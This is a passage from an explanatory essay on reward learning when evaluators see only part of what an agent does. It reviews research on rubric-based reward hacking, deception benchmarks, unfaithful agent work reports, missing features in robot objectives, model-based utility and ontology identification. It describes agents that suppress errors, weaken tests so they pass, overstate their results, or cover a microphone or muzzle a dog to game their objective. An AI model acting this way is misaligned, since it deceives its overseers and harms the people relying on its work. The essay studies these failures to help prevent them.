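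Developers can do better if they know what the evaluator believes, but some ambiguity may remain. In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. Developers can infer only an average value for these two outcomes from the evaluator's choices, and those choices are compatible with reward functions that make suppressing errors optimal. Lang and colleagues simulated four small cases. Standard RLHF failed in all four, and a version with the correct model of the evaluator's beliefs found the best policy in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. A follow-up, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), also models the features that the evaluator thinks in terms of. In the simplest case, developers train the reward model only on what the evaluator saw, even if they have the full record.

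*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) replaces the latest observation in the reward model's input with a probability for each hidden state, given the whole history of observations and actions. This lets the reward differ between two histories that end in the same observation. But the probabilities come from a learned model of the environment, so errors in that model carry over into the reward.

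Zolnouri and Cayci's bound on the error in the learned reward has three parts. The first comes from having a limited number of comparisons, and collecting four times as many roughly halves it. The second comes from errors in the estimated probabilities, and the third from a term that keeps the estimate stable. Extra comparisons don't directly reduce the second or third part. With the stabilising term they choose, both grow roughly with the square root of the error in the probabilities, so beyond some point developers gain more by improving the environment model than by collecting more comparisons.

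This result needs strong assumptions. The set of hidden states is finite and contains the true ones, the reward is linear in known features, and people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with correct probabilities for the hidden states. The influence of the environment's past states must also fade fairly quickly. If observations identify the state almost perfectly, the next-state distributions from any two current states must overlap by more than about 75%. An installation that never recovers from a failure would violate this condition. Zolnouri and Cayci checked their results only on synthetic data, and their method cannot assign a probability to a hidden state that the developers never included.

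### Rubrics as an outcome space

When there is no simple way to check whether an answer is good, developers can write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for each prompt. An AI judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria with the desired mark. The outcome space is then the set of possible combinations of marks. Ten criteria allow at most 1,024 combinations, and answers with the same marks get the same reward. Many of the distinctions a rubric loses are present in the text, so a reader without the rubric could still notice them.

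*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric gives full marks to any answer that mentions limewater turning milky, whether the answer also adds irrelevant chemistry or the useful remark that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model against fixed rubrics on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, using either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models then marked the answers against the same rubrics. The paper reports the share, by weight, of the judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose during training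 from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

The stronger judge reduced marking errors but could not add criteria that the rubric lacked. After medical training with that judge, panel members who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

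Criteria that reward an answer for containing something made up 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, and criteria that check for errors or unwanted content made up 8.6%. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect this imbalance caused the decline, but their evidence is correlational. They also ran each configuration only once, and a panel of AI models may share some of the judges' blind spots.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random selection of criteria from the rubric at each training step. This makes it harder for a model to exploit the quirks of particular criteria, but if the full rubric omits factual correctness, the remaining criteria will never include it.

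Rezaei and colleagues instead add criteria during training. At each step, an AI model compares answers from the current policy with answers from a control policy, such as the original model. It lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria. This improved results by up to 8% over fixed rubrics on several public benchmarks and on held-out questions with human-written rubrics. They also prove that if the true reward is a weighted sum of criteria, the error in the direction of a training step is at most proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria.

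The AI model is instructed to base every new criterion on one of the two answers. It can notice when answers start to include self-praise, which had fooled AI judges in earlier work. But if neither answer shows whether the tests ran, comparing them gives the model no basis for a criterion about that. *DR Tulu* (2025) also uses web searches, because a rubric written by a language model alone covers only what that model knows. *EvoRubric* (2026) trains the answering model to write criteria itself.

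Careful authors can still leave out a distinction. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tests generated rubrics on 169 tasks in which the evidence doesn't support the requested conclusion. Each task comes with a specification of what an honest answer must and must not claim. An early specification for a question about vitamin D guarded only against overstating the evidence that it reduces mortality, so a flat statement that it does not passed as honest.

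### Richer inputs and better-informed judges

A developer can respond by giving the judge more information. A log of the agent's commands would show whether it ran the 42 tests, so a function of the report and the log can score the two worlds differently. For coding tasks, the judge in *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for deception by AI agents, receives the code and tests from before and after the agent's changes, the full log of tool calls, and the results of hidden checks that the evaluator runs afterwards. This is enough to expose an agent that weakened a test to make it pass.

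The judge also has to use the information. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* cites evidence that AI judges can rely on superficial signs of completion, such as confident closing language.

Internal signals can extend the input further. Mason and Anand measured the entropy of a model's predictions for each word or part of a word, or how spread out the probabilities are. This gave an AUC of 0.757 for detecting fabrications, better than any of their text features but far from reliable. Asking the models how confident they were gave AUCs of 0.28 to 0.36, worse than guessing, because they reported the most confidence in their fabrications.

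Even with a complete log, an evaluator may not be able to find out what they want to know. The hidden checks in *DecepEval* show the final state of the code, but not whether the agent knew about a defect. So if the agent saw only passing tests and reported them accurately, *DecepEval* treats a defect found by the hidden checks as an ordinary error.

*Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with an agent that matches orders to delivery records. Three scripted episodes received identical proxy and true scores, although some exploited the scoring and one was an honest failure. The agent's reports could mislead a judge, because the report from the honest failure overstated its accuracy, while the report from an episode that excluded required orders was literally true. To tell the episodes apart, the evaluators had to repair the exploited part of the scoring and recalculate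 the score. Even this comparison cannot distinguish a deliberate shortcut from confusion.

Logs also end before all the consequences of the agent's work have appeared. The 42 tests might pass in two worlds with identical logs and therefore identical scores, even though in one world a customer's system produces dates in a format that the parser misreads. The developers could add a test for that format, but first someone has to realise that it matters.

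## Can a learner notice that no candidate fits, and add what is missing?

A designer can notice that a set of candidates is missing something without knowing what it is. The house robot, after watching its owner choose careful cleaning every day, settles on "clean is good". With β set to 5, that candidate predicts she will choose fast cleaning on 62% of days. If the prediction were right, the chance of ten days without a fast clean would be about 1 in 16,000. The posterior doesn't show this poor fit, so to detect it the robot has to compare its best candidate's predictions with what she actually did.

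### Apparent rationality as a warning

A robot can make a rough version of this comparison by estimating β along with the objective. Under "clean is good", the probability of careful cleaning is

exp(0.9β) / (exp(β) + exp(0.9β) + 1).

This is highest when exp(β) = 9, so the best-fitting β is ln 9, or about 2.2. The robot then predicts fast cleaning on 52% of days, careful cleaning on 42% and no cleaning on 6%. This fit makes the owner look less rational than the designers had assumed, even though she has made the same choice every day.

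The fitted β depends only on the average value that "clean is good" gives to the plans she chose, which is 0.9 here. Suppose an absent-minded owner cares only about the floor and picks the three plans on 52%, 42% and 6% of days. Her choices have the same average value, so the robot fits the same β. From β alone, the robot cannot tell her from an owner who cares about something it cannot represent. It could tell them apart with a full record of choices, because the absent-minded owner would clean fast on about five days out of ten. But a robot that has to react to a single push on its arm has no such record.

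Dragan and her co-authors studied this case in 2018, with the robot whose user pushes it away from her body. The robot knows how far it is from the table but not how far it is from her. Her push also happens to lower the arm, so a robot that takes every push at face value learns to move closer to the table. But someone who wanted the arm lower would have pushed it straight down. The robot therefore calculates the smallest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount, and compares the two:

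β̂ = k / (2 × (actual effort − smallest effort)).

Effort is the squared size of the push, and k is the number of dimensions in which the user can push. With k = 7 and an actual effort of 10, β̂ is 7 if the smallest sufficient effort is 9.5, and the push looks like a sensible way to change the known features. If an effort of 1 would have been enough, β̂ is about 0.4, and the user probably wanted something else.

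The robot uses β̂ to estimate the probability that the push concerned one of its features, based on a calibration set of pushes whose purpose the experimenters knew. This probability determines how much the robot changes its feature weights. If the probability is zero, the weights stay the same.

### Tests on a robot arm

To calibrate the method, the researchers asked 12 people to push a seven-jointed robot arm once while it carried a cup. Each person tried to correct the arm's distance from the table, its distance from the person or the angle of the cup. They then recalculated β̂ with different features removed from the robot's list. β̂ was significantly higher when the list included the feature the person was trying to correct (p = 0.0017). Pushes meant to correct a missing feature still changed the listed features noticeably, so a robot that trusted every push would have learned something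 false.

In the main study, 12 participants corrected the arm in four tasks. In two, it carried the cup too high, and in the other two, it held the cup at the wrong angle. The robot had the relevant feature in one task of each pair and lacked it in the other. Every participant worked with both the cautious learner and one that treated every push as reliable, without knowing how either worked. The researchers measured regret, here the difference in feature values between the robot's path and the desired path. When the feature was missing, the cautious learner had significantly lower regret (p = 0.001). When the robot had the feature, they found no difference (p = 0.9991).

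Participants also reported that the cautious robot made fewer unwanted changes (p = 0.0046). They did not find it significantly better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted. This makes sense, since the method stops a robot from learning a wrong objective but doesn't help it learn what the person actually wants.

The study was small, and the researchers showed participants the path to teach so that everyone had the same known objective. A follow-up, *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), reports the same correction results with the same statistics, so the two papers count as one test of corrections. It also reports that the cautious robot's weights changed less when the feature was missing (p = 0.0025).

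Whether a robot does better by learning less depends on the prior it falls back on. With equal priors, a house robot that ignored its owner would choose a random plan, worth 0.58, while one that learned from her would clean fast, worth only 0.19. But if the designers had given "clean is good" a higher prior, the robot would clean fast even if it ignored her.

### When a known feature stands in for a missing one

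The new part of the 2020 paper concerns whole demonstrations. Twelve people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's candidate objectives combined three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. It considered 19 sets of weights, each with nine values of β from 0.01 to 100, and updated a joint probability distribution over all the combinations.

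| Instruction to participants | Feature on the robot's list? | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep away from the laptop | Yes | The right objective with a high β, from 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
| Keep away from your body | No | No clear objective, and a low β |
| Keep away from your body, from a new starting position | No | "Avoid the laptop" with a high β from some demonstrations, and a low β from others |
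| Keep close to the table | Yes | No clear objective from a single demonstration, but the right one from all 12 |

The first two cases went as the researchers had hoped. In the third, some of the paths that kept the coffee away from the person also kept it away from the laptop, and from those paths the robot confidently inferred the wrong objective. Other participants took a short path that ignored the laptop, and with all 12 demonstrations the robot's confidence was low. The robot needed varied demonstrations to detect that its candidate objectives were missing something.

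The fourth case came closer to a false alarm. The robot's table feature added up the cup's distance from the table at every point on the path, so the best path dropped straight to the table and stayed there. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which looked natural to them, but the robot interpreted the departure from its best path as carelessness.

Bobu and colleagues think the biggest limitation is that a robot can mistake a missing feature for slight noise. The house robot makes this mistake even when it fits β, because "clean is good" still makes fifty choices of careful cleaning almost 100,000 times as probable as indifference does. The robot therefore cleans fast. A larger set of candidates can make a missing feature harder to detect, because some candidate will probably fit any single choice. Bobu and colleagues expect that only larger and more varied data will expose the problem.

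They also point out that a low β could come from a wrong model of people. The owner might have the objective the robot expects but not choose actions with Boltzmann probabilities. In that case, adding features would be the wrong fix.

### Records that contain no misfit

A threshold for β also depends on the scale of the utilities, because doubling every utility and halving β leaves the predictions unchanged. Bobu and colleagues therefore fix the overall size of the weights before comparing values of β, and recommend calibrating the threshold on simulated examples.

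Suppose the house robot watches its owner only while the dog is away at a kennel, safe from anything the robot does. Under U\*, fast cleaning is then worth 1, careful cleaning 0.96 and doing nothing 0.6. The gaps between these values are exactly 0.4 times the gaps under "clean is good". The robot therefore cannot distinguish an owner who follows U\* with β = 5 from one who follows "clean is good" with β = 2.

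The fit is perfect, but the fitted β is lower than the 2.2 the robot found when the missing dog distorted its conclusions. An alarm set to go off when β is below 2.1 would go off in the household where the model predicts every choice correctly, but not in the one where it fails.

No statistical test on the kennel records can reveal that the dog matters, because "Clean is good" gives every choice in them its correct probability. The robot learns to clean fast and keeps doing so when the dog comes home, when that plan is worth 0.19. A check can detect a missing variable only if that variable affected the recorded choices.

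### Teaching a robot a new feature

A robot that detects a correction it cannot explain can ask for help. It could request full demonstrations and train a network on everything it senses, but such networks may generalise badly to situations far from the demonstrations. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) proposed asking only about the missing feature. When β̂ falls below a threshold, the robot asks for *feature traces*. To teach it about the laptop, for instance, a person places the robot's arm above the laptop and then moves it away until the distance feels comfortable.

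The feature should fall along each trace, from near 1 at the start to near 0 at the end, so the robot can infer which of any two states in a trace has more of the feature. A trace of 11 states contains 55 such pairs, so ten traces give 550. Another 90 comparisons treat the starts of different traces as equal to one another, and likewise the ends. The robot trains a small neural network on these 640 comparisons, allowing for some human error. It then adds the network's output to its list of features with a weight of zero, and uses the original push to adjust that weight.

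The researchers tested six features, including the height above the table, the angle of the cup and a person's personal space, and measured the learned features on 10,000 arm positions, many of them far from the traces. They report that the method needed much less human input than learning from demonstrations and produced rewards that generalised better. Their evidence is from an expert teaching a physical arm and from a simulated study with people new to the method. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the approach to teaching before the robot starts work. A person teaches each feature separately, then the reward that combines them.

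The new feature is still a function of the robot's existing inputs, in this case 27 numbers for the positions of the joints and objects, together with the rotation of the hand. The network picked up false correlations when it received both positions and rotations, so the researchers trained each feature on one or the other. Someone therefore had to know which kind of input was relevant for each feature.

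If the house robot senses only the floor, its owner cannot teach it about the dog this way. She could lead it from scenes with a hurt dog to scenes with a healthy one, but its sensors would read "clean" each time. Because the inputs are identical, any function of them would stay constant along the trace instead of decreasing.

A microphone would make the traces different, but the robot might learn the wrong feature from them. If the hurt dog yelps and the healthy one is quiet, the simplest feature that fits is the amount of noise recorded. A robot trained to reduce that noise can cover the microphone with a cloth. To rule this out, the owner would need traces in which the microphone is silent for a bad reason, such as a cloth over it, and she might not think to include them until the robot has already covered the microphone.

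### Deciding which features to ask about

A language model given a description of the task can suggest features that the designers forgot. *Asking Smarter Questions* cites *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (2024) for this approach. A model told about a cleaning robot in a home with pets might well suggest "distance to the dog". To use this feature, the robot still needs a sensor that can locate the dog.

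Longer lists create a different problem, because the people who teach a robot rarely pay equal attention to every item. In an example from *Robots That Know What to Ask*, a person demonstrating how to carry coffee concentrates on keeping the cup upright and passes a laptop at various distances. The robot cannot tell whether she doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy to think about it.

The paper replaces the single β with one for each feature, so that the probability of a path τ is proportional to

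exp( Σᵢ βᵢ × θᵢ × φᵢ(τ) ),

where φᵢ is the total of feature i along the path and θᵢ is its weight in the person's reward. If βᵢ is zero, the demonstrations are equally probable for every value of θᵢ, so they contain no information about it. The robot looks for features that vary widely across demonstrations, using simulations to work out how much variation to expect from someone who is paying attention. It then names the doubtful feature and asks for new demonstrations that take it into account.

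The paper tested these requests with 12 people and a physical robot arm. The robot asked for demonstrations in one of three ways: without guidance, after showing its current behaviour, or after naming the feature it was unsure about. Naming the feature raised the learned reward by 0.021 on a normalised scale, while the other two requests lowered it by 0.018 and 0.016. Much of this advantage arose because the robot, after naming the feature, could assume that people had attended to that feature and weight their demonstrations accordingly. When the researchers applied the same weighting to all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant.

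In *Asking Smarter Questions*, a follow-up by the same researchers, the robot shows people two paths and asks which they prefer, choosing the pair that it expects to reduce its uncertainty most. Before asking, it keeps what it learned from the demonstrations about well-taught features, discards what it learned about poorly taught ones, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero.

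In two simulated scenes, this starting point beat the standard one, which keeps the beliefs from the demonstrations unchanged, by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, averaged over 20 set-ups. The largest gain was 30.8%. In a study with 12 people, both the edited beliefs and an explanation naming the doubtful feature significantly improved the learned reward, and they worked better together. This study did not test the diagnosis, because the robot received the correct list of poorly taught features in every condition.

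In simulation, the explanations helped at first when only one feature was in doubt, but the results then got worse. People who attend only to the distance from a person give no information about how to balance that distance against the angle of the cup.

Both papers assume that the candidate list contains every feature that matters. They address the case where the true objective is in the prior's support but the data don't reveal it. This is easier than the case where the true objective has zero prior probability, in which, for example, a house robot with only the floor on its list would never ask about the dog.

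The methods could even make the robot overlook an unusual objective, because both use a language model to decide which features matter for the task. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, the model must judge whether ignoring a feature would commonly lead to a clearly bad outcome, and reject the feature if the answer is unclear. The robot might therefore never ask an owner about an uncommon wish. The method in *Asking Smarter Questions* is less strict in principle, because it treats any weight on a rejected feature as improbable rather than impossible. However, when the robot names the features in doubt, it counts the answers as evidence about those features only, so the answers cannot restore a feature that the model rejected.

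### A hypothesis that means "none of the above"

If nobody can name the missing feature, designers can still reserve some probability for the hypothesis that every listed candidate is wrong, which philosophers of science call a *catch-all* hypothesis. This keeps the robot from becoming completely certain of a bad candidate. But applying Bayes' theorem requires knowing how probable the evidence would be if the catch-all were true, which is hard to work out because the catch-all covers an unlimited variety of objectives, and the evidence would be more probable under some than others.

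Suppose the house robot starts with a probability of 0.99 for "clean is good" and 0.01 for the catch-all, then sees the owner choose careful cleaning ten times. Under "clean is good", each choice has a probability of 0.376. If the designers assume that each choice has a probability of 1/3 under the catch-all, as it would if the owner chose at random, the catch-all's probability falls to 0.003. If they assume 0.8, it rises to 0.95. The designers cannot determine from the ten choices which number to use.

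The catch-all also has no utility function, so it can't be used to rank plans. Suppose the designers tell the robot to assume the worst wherever the catch-all might be true. If "none of the above" could mean any objective at all, the worst case is equally bad for every plan, including doing nothing, so the robot ranks its plans exactly as it would under "clean is good" alone.

It can still justify caution if the designers add an assumption about which plans are safe. For instance, they might assume that if the catch-all is true, a plan that the owner has never chosen could be worse by as much as 1 than a plan she chooses regularly. Under "clean is good", fast cleaning is better than careful cleaning by only 0.1. If the catch-all has probability p, a robot that prepares for the worst sticks to careful cleaning once

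p × 1 > (1 − p) × 0.1,

or when p is more than 1/11. It then achieves 0.96 without knowing about the dog. This works because the owner was looking after the dog when she made the choices that the robot observed. In the kennel example, the familiar plan is fast cleaning, and the same rule would recommend it after the dog came home.

*Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2017) goes further and assigns a utility to consequences that a person cannot yet imagine. The theory infers this utility from the person's choices, so it measures her attitude to the unknown. A designer could give a robot such a number for ranking its plans, but the number would contain no information about what the robot's owner cares about.

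### Making room for a new hypothesis

Suppose someone does think of the dog. Conditionalization cannot introduce the new candidate, because it only redistributes probability among hypotheses the robot already has. *"Reverse Bayesianism"* (Karni and Vierø, 2013) proposes a rule for this step. When a person becomes aware of new possibilities, the rule scales down the probabilities of the old ones by the same factor, so their ratios stay the same. The name refers to the similarity with ordinary updating, which eliminates possibilities and preserves the ratios between those that remain. Karni and Vierø derive the rule from axioms about how a person's choices should stay consistent as her awareness grows.

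For example, suppose the robot gives "clean is good" a probability of 0.9 and "dirty is good" 0.1, and the designers add U\* with a probability of 0.2. The old candidates then have 0.72 and 0.08, still a ratio of nine to one. The rule does not determine the 0.2, so the designers have to choose it. If they choose zero, U\* is still excluded.

Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson (2021), in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, object that a new possibility can change how likely the old ones are relative to each other. In one example, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when your partner had claimed to be working late. You conclude that they are having an affair and are not merely good friends. Then someone suggests a possibility you had not thought of, that they are planning a surprise party for you. This makes an affair less likely relative to friendship. A rule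 that preserved the old ratio between the two probabilities would not allow this change.

The house robot can face the same situation. Suppose it starts with "clean is good" and "dirty is good" equally likely, proposes fast cleaning, and the owner presses the off switch. With β = 5, "dirty is good" is now about 148 times as likely as "clean is good". The designers then add U\*, giving all three candidates equal probability before the press. Under U\*, the owner presses the switch with probability 0.89, because fast cleaning would endanger the dog. U\* also ranks a clean floor above a dirty one, so the odds that the owner prefers dirty floors to clean ones fall to about 1.1 to 1.

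Whether reverse Bayesianism holds here depends on what the old hypothesis meant. A defender could say that it does, because the ratio between the two original functions is still 148 to 1. But while the robot knew only about floors, it could not distinguish "she prefers clean floors" from "she cares about nothing but clean floors". Once the dog is in its ontology, these are different claims, and the rule preserves the ratio for only one of them. Designers who carry an old probability into a larger set of candidates have to decide which claim it was about.

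### What old evidence can do for a new hypothesis

In *New Theory about Old Evidence*, Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn (2016) combine a catch-all with a rule for adding new hypotheses. Their *open-minded Bayesianism* gives the catch-all a set of possible probability assignments instead of definite probabilities. When someone formulates a new hypothesis, it comes out of the catch-all, and a smaller catch-all remains. As in reverse Bayesianism, the ratios between the old hypotheses' probabilities stay the same.

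In one version of the theory, all definite probabilities are conditional on the current list of candidates. After fifty choices, the house robot is 99.8% sure of "clean is good", given that one of its three candidates is true. The figure does not measure how likely it is that one of them is true. A robot that ignores this condition and treats the figure as its overall confidence has no reason to wait for its owner's approval.

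Under the theory, evidence that arrived before a hypothesis can also count in its favour. Suppose the designers add U\* after ten choices of careful cleaning, and judge that its odds against "clean is good" would have been 1 to 200 at the outset. U\* gives each choice a probability of 0.84, compared with 0.376 under "clean is good". If the robot goes back over the ten choices, the odds become about 16 to 1 in favour of U\*. If it has kept only its posterior, it needs seven new choices before U\* leads. The records must also show which plan the owner chose. A log of whether the floor ended up clean would not help, because U\* differs from "clean is good" in how it values the plans that produce a clean floor.

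Going back over old records is risky because people tend to invent hypotheses that fit them. Suppose the designers also add a candidate that gives careful cleaning a utility of 1 and the other two plans 0, as though the owner liked watching careful work. This candidate gives each of her choices a probability of 0.987, so after ten choices its odds relative to U\* have grown by a factor of nearly five. Under both candidates, the robot should clean carefully, and seeing her choose again among the same three plans would not change what it does. But only U\* gives the robot a reason to keep bleach away from the dog.

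## Does defining utility over a learned world model remove the limit?

So far, every way of telling the house robot about the dog has required a person to think of the dog first. A robot that learned its own model of the house might discover the dog without help, because learning algorithms can add hidden variables that nobody listed in advance if those variables improve predictions. If the designers could define utility over the learned model's variables, they would no longer have to choose the whole ontology themselves.

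Hibbard proposed *model-based utility functions* in 2012 to stop agents from faking their observations, as Ring and Orseau's agents do with the delusion box. An agent with such a function infers a model of its environment from its interaction history, then computes utility from the model's internal state. Hibbard drew the idea from how he thinks about his dogs. When they are out of sight and he hears nothing, he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he judges how happy they are from that belief.

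### From history to model to utility

The agent considers many programs, each of which predicts observations from actions and may keep internal variables. Given a history h, it selects the most probable program, q0, which is the program q that maximises

P(h | q) × 2^(−|q|),

where |q| is the program's length in bits. In one of Hibbard's illustrations, a program predicts a 1 with probability 0.8 and a 0 with probability 0.2 at every step. It gives the observations 1, 0, 1 a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. A program that treats each observation as a fair coin flip gives them 0.125, so if it is five bits shorter, the agent selects it. After 100 observations, 80 of them 1s, the longer program leads by about 7 million to one.

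The internal variables of q0 take a sequence of values over time, written z. The designers' utility function takes both h and z as inputs. The agent doesn't observe z, so it averages over the possibilities:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q0) × u_q0(h, z), summed over all z.

Suppose the house robot's learned model has a variable for whether the dog is hurt, and the designers define U\* on that variable and the floor. After a fast clean and silence from an uncovered microphone, the model puts the probability that the dog is hurt at 2/3. The utility of this history is 2/3 × 0.1 + 1/3 × 1 = 0.40, as before. However, the designers no longer have to build the injury rate into the score, because the robot learns it. If its model initially predicts that fast cleaning hurts the dog 2% of the time, the robot values a fast clean at 0.982. If vet's bills later raise that estimate to 90%, the value falls to 0.19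 and the robot switches to careful cleaning, although its objective hasn't changed. The neighbour who keeps her dog in the garden can use the same utility function, because only the facts about her dog are different.

### What the designers need to know

The designers must write the utility function before the agent has a model. Hibbard therefore gives the agent a temporary training objective that makes it explore and learn until a chosen time M. After that, the agent pursues its real objective, perhaps alternating with further training.

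How the designers can write the real objective depends on what they know about the environment. If they know it completely, as with chess, they can program the model themselves and define utility on its states. If they know nothing about it, Hibbard considers a model-based utility function impossible, and he adds that other kinds of agent are no better off. The designers of a reinforcement learner must know that its reward signal accurately indicates what it should do, even though the learner seems to need no knowledge of its environment.

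The physical world falls between these extremes. Designers know that it contains people, companies and pollutants, but they can't program a full model of something so complex. They also can't refer to a variable in the agent's model by name, because the agent hasn't created it yet. So they write a *specification*, a description that an algorithm will later match to some structure in the learned model. To specify a person, they could supply a name, an address, a physical description and photographs. Hibbard assumes that a suitable matching algorithm exists and doesn't discuss how it would work.

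### An agent that declines to blind itself

Hibbard's first example is small enough to check by hand. The environment has three variables, s, r and v, each equal to 0 or 1. At every step they change together:

- s becomes 1 if exactly one of the old r and v was 1, and 0 otherwise. With probability 0.01, it takes the opposite value.
- r takes the old value of s.
- v takes the old value of r.

The agent sees s on one display and v on another, but has no display for r. Its action consists of a guess, a switch, and two values. The switch makes the displays show those two values instead of s and v. The agent gets a utility of 1 when its guess equals the environment variable that neither display shows, and 0 otherwise.

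During training, the agent finds that the displays usually cycle through seven steps: 10, 00, 11, 10, 11, 01, 01. The pair 10 is followed once by 00 and once by 11, so the current pair can't determine the next one. Two binary variables have only four combinations, so a cycle of seven steps requires a third. If the agent overwrites the displays for a few steps and then stops, the cycle usually continues as if nothing had happened. The variables that track the cycle must therefore be separate from the displays.

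Several sets of rules might still explain the cycle, and the agent prefers the shortest. Hibbard wrote a program to test all 1,458 candidates that use one logical operation and two simple assignments, counting different starting values separately. Only the true rules reproduced the cycle. The argument is not a proof, because the data are noisy and a coincidence in them could suggest a false rule, such as one in which the agent's guesses influence s. Hibbard considers this very unlikely after long training.

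The matching algorithm now searches for a variable that neither display shows, and finds r. Since r always equals the previous value of s, an agent that leaves its displays alone knows r exactly and scores 1 at every step. An agent that overwrites them has to extrapolate from what it last saw. By Hibbard's equations, its guess is right 96% of the time after 7 unseen changes in s, 72% after 70 and 51% after 350. Overwriting the displays doesn't raise the agent's utility, because utility depends on r, which the switch doesn't affect. The agent also predicts that its guesses would become less accurate, so it leaves the switch off.

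In his second example, the agent must predict a variable that it does observe, and that variable takes a new random value every fourth step. An agent that keeps observing the variable scores 0.875 on average, and one that blinds itself scores 0.5.

Hibbard acknowledges that two examples don't prove that any broad class of agents will avoid self-delusion. He also points out that the incentive to observe comes from uncertainty. If the environment is deterministic and the agent has learned it accurately, further observations don't improve its predictions, so it has no reason to keep its sensors working. An agent that wrongly believed both conditions held could disable its sensors and never discover the mistake.

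He also proves that an agent of any type will not rewrite its own utility function under certain assumptions, mainly that the environment can't read or alter the agent's program and that the agent modifies itself only for a strict gain. The result also applies when the utility function is misspecified, so the agent would leave the error in place.

### What the prior now contains

Hibbard gives his agent a single specification, whereas Dewey's value learner has a pool of candidate utility functions. Designers could combine the two ideas by assigning probabilities to several specifications. The robot might consider "the owner cares about the floor" and "the owner cares about the floor and the dog", and match these words to its world model once it has learned one.

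The designers no longer choose the domain of the candidate functions, but they still fix the list of specifications and the matching algorithm in advance. The learned model plays the role of the coarse-graining map φ. U\* is available to the learner only if the model distinguishes worlds to which U\* assigns different values and some specification on the list matches the right parts of the model.

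In a review of the essay *The Pointers Problem*, Kosoy describes a way to define one utility function across many models. The designers fix a coarse "ontological model" and define the reward r on its states. The agent can consider any number of detailed hypotheses, but each must come with a map ι from its own states to the coarse ones. The reward of a detailed state s is then r(ι(s)). For example, the coarse model could include the floor and the dog without specifying how either changes. The agent could then learn almost anything about cleaning and injuries, as long as the map for each hypothesis specified which states count as "dog hurt".

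The formula r(ι(s)) has the same form as u(φ(ω)), so a coarse model that contains only the floor still excludes U\*, however detailed the hypotheses are. Kosoy calls the ontological model immutable. Her proposal allows flexible beliefs about its variables but doesn't add new variables to the objective.

### Nothing in the model matches

If nothing in the learned model matches a specification, Hibbard's agent either fails or keeps learning in case a match appears. Soares and others at MIRI studied this problem as *ontology identification*, the task of finding, in a system's own world model, the things an objective is meant to be about.

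A standard example is a machine that makes as much diamond as possible, because diamond can be defined precisely by its carbon atoms and their bonds. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article from an online encyclopedia that covers AI alignment, distinguishes two things the designers may not know. They may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of, since there could be something beneath quarks. Or they may know this but be unable to tell which parts of the machine's model represent diamonds.

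The second problem already arises for AIXI, whose hypotheses can be any program that predicts its inputs. If the input comes from a webcam, the designers know that a program's output predicts the webcam's data, but they don't know what anything inside the program means. A program might contain a perfect simulation of every atom on Earth in a format nobody could recognise.

The designers could allow only programs in a format they understand. Arbital describes an agent whose hypotheses are all simulations of atoms obeying the physics of about 1900. Each carbon atom has the label 6 and a list of its neighbours, so a short function can measure the amount of diamond in any simulation. But the real world obeys quantum mechanics, so no hypothesis represents it directly. The simplest hypothesis that fits the data may be a giant computer, built from classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics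 and sends the results to the agent's webcam. The agent then tries to increase the amount of diamond in the imaginary universe that contains this computer.

Soares considers a system that can learn the better physics. Its designers hard-code a tool that finds atoms in its first model, and the system later learns a model made of protons, neutrons and electrons. If the tool finds no carbon in this new model, the system is indifferent between all the outcomes the model predicts. Suppose the system assigns probability 0.999999 to the new model and the rest to the old one, in which carbon atoms are fundamental. One plan would make a tonne of diamond only if the new model is right, and another would make a gram only if the old model is right. The system scores the first plan at zero and the second slightly above zero, so it chooses the second.

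Arbital notes that an agent with a constant utility on every universe made of quarks behaves exactly like one that assigns them all zero probability. A failed match therefore has the same effect on behaviour as a badly restricted prior, even when the agent's beliefs about physics are correct.

The article suggests requiring hypotheses to use a rich causal language, so that designers can search them for categories and causes. A matching algorithm could then look for something made of units that each bind to four similar units, which is the structure of diamond, or for whatever causes pictures of diamonds.

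### Several things match

A search for causes usually finds more than one. Suppose the designers of the house robot specify the dog's suffering as the cause of the yelps in a set of recordings. In the learned model, an injury causes a sound in the room and the sound causes a recording, so both the injury and the sound match. If the algorithm selects the sound, the robot no longer benefits from covering the microphone, because the sound is still in the room, but it does benefit from muzzling the dog.

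The robot could average over the matches. Assume that a hurt dog yelps unless it wears a muzzle and a healthy dog never does. Fast cleaning with a muzzle is then worth 1 if the specification means the sound and 0.19 if it means the injury. Careful cleaning is worth 0.96 either way. If w is the probability of the sound, the robot muzzles the dog and cleans fast once

w × 1 + (1 − w) × 0.19 > 0.96,

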